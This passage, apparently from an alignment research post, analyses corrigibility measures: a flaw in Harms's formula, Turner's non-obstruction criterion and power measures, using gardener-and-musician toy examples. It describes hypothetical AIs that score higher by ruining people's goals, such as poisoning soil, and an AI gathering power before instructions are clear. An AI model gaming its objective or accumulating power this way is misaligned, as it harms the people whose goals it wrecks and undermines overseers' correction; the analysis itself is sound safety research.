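The second and third AIs tie when Q contains only two values, but adding more values breaks the tie in favor of the worse AI. If Q also contains people who want orchards, the AI can ruin the world for them by poisoning the soil, and a real gardener's loss again cancels out of the score. The more values in Q an outcome violates, the higher the AI scores by bringing it about.

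Harms considered deleting the second term, which would leave an average of how well people's actions serve each set of values. He also considered adding another layer of imaginary values, but he preferred to discard the formula. He had warned from the start that it was certainly wrong in some ways and shouldn't be central to any training process, and had recommended training on carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour instead. So the flaw rules out the formula, one of the methods listed in Potham and Harms, but doesn't affect the methods that rely on examples. It is still a bad sign that none of his other readers appeared to notice the flaw for a year.

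Harms still defends the wider agenda. He argues that a near miss when aiming at human values could be catastrophic, while an AI that is almost corrigible might still let people find and fix the fault. He also thinks corrigibility is a much simpler target than human values, and that mixing it with other goals is risky because those goals may override it. But he has become less confident that developers could get there by small steps. Potham and Harms had suggested that corrigibility might reinforce itself, with a nearly corrigible AI helping people to make it more so. Harms now objects that two designs can behave almost equally well but be built quite differently, so the last improvement might require a new kind of system. Unless researchers have a good theory of what to look for, he expects the visible signs of trouble to disappear long before the underlying problems are fixed. He thinks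 it would almost certainly be wiser to wait before building such an AI.

### What a rule for every goal prevents

Non-obstruction, like Harms's formula, compares two values. Harms's formula is dangerous because the AI controls both values and can widen the gap by lowering the second. In non-obstruction, the baseline is the value of a world in which nobody switched the AI on, and nothing the AI does after activation can lower it. If the gardener and the musician would each get 5 by their own efforts, the AI that wrecks everything takes them both to −100 and fails for both goals. We would lose this protection if we replaced the fixed baseline with the outcome of shutting the AI down halfway through.

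The AI that obeys and wrecks the other pursuit passes at activation, because a gardener and a musician would each get 10. It fails only under Turner's stricter requirement that the condition also hold later. Once the AI has made music impossible, a principal who wanted music from that day on would get −100, compared with 5 in a world that never had the AI.

Deleting Harms's second term stops the AI from gaining by ruin, but a high average can still hide a loss to some people. Suppose Q gives gardens a weight of 90% and music 10%, and the principal's first instruction is too vague to show which they want. An AI that plants gardens immediately gets an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9. One that asks first loses some time and delivers 8 to either kind of person. Planting has the higher average, even though a principal who wants music gets 0 from it and would have had 5 without the AI. Harms worried about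 a more serious version, in which the AI gathers power for the sake of typical values until somebody's words become clear. Planting immediately fails the non-obstruction criterion and asking first passes, whatever the weights are.

The rule doesn't prefer asking to sitting idle, though, since an idle AI leaves both people at 5 and passes too. A measure of power is useful for choosing between them. A developer could first discard every policy that obstructs some goal in S and then choose the remaining one that increases power most. With vague instructions, that policy would be to ask. In the village, it could be to warn people about the well. Because the developer ranks only the policies that pass, a flawed measure of power can lead them to miss an opportunity, but not to choose a policy that helps one protected goal by causing a loss to another.

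Applying the strict rule first has a drawback. A developer using any of the averages would choose Collman's AI that gets people to think before they build a hairstyle utopia, but would already have rejected it under the strict rule.
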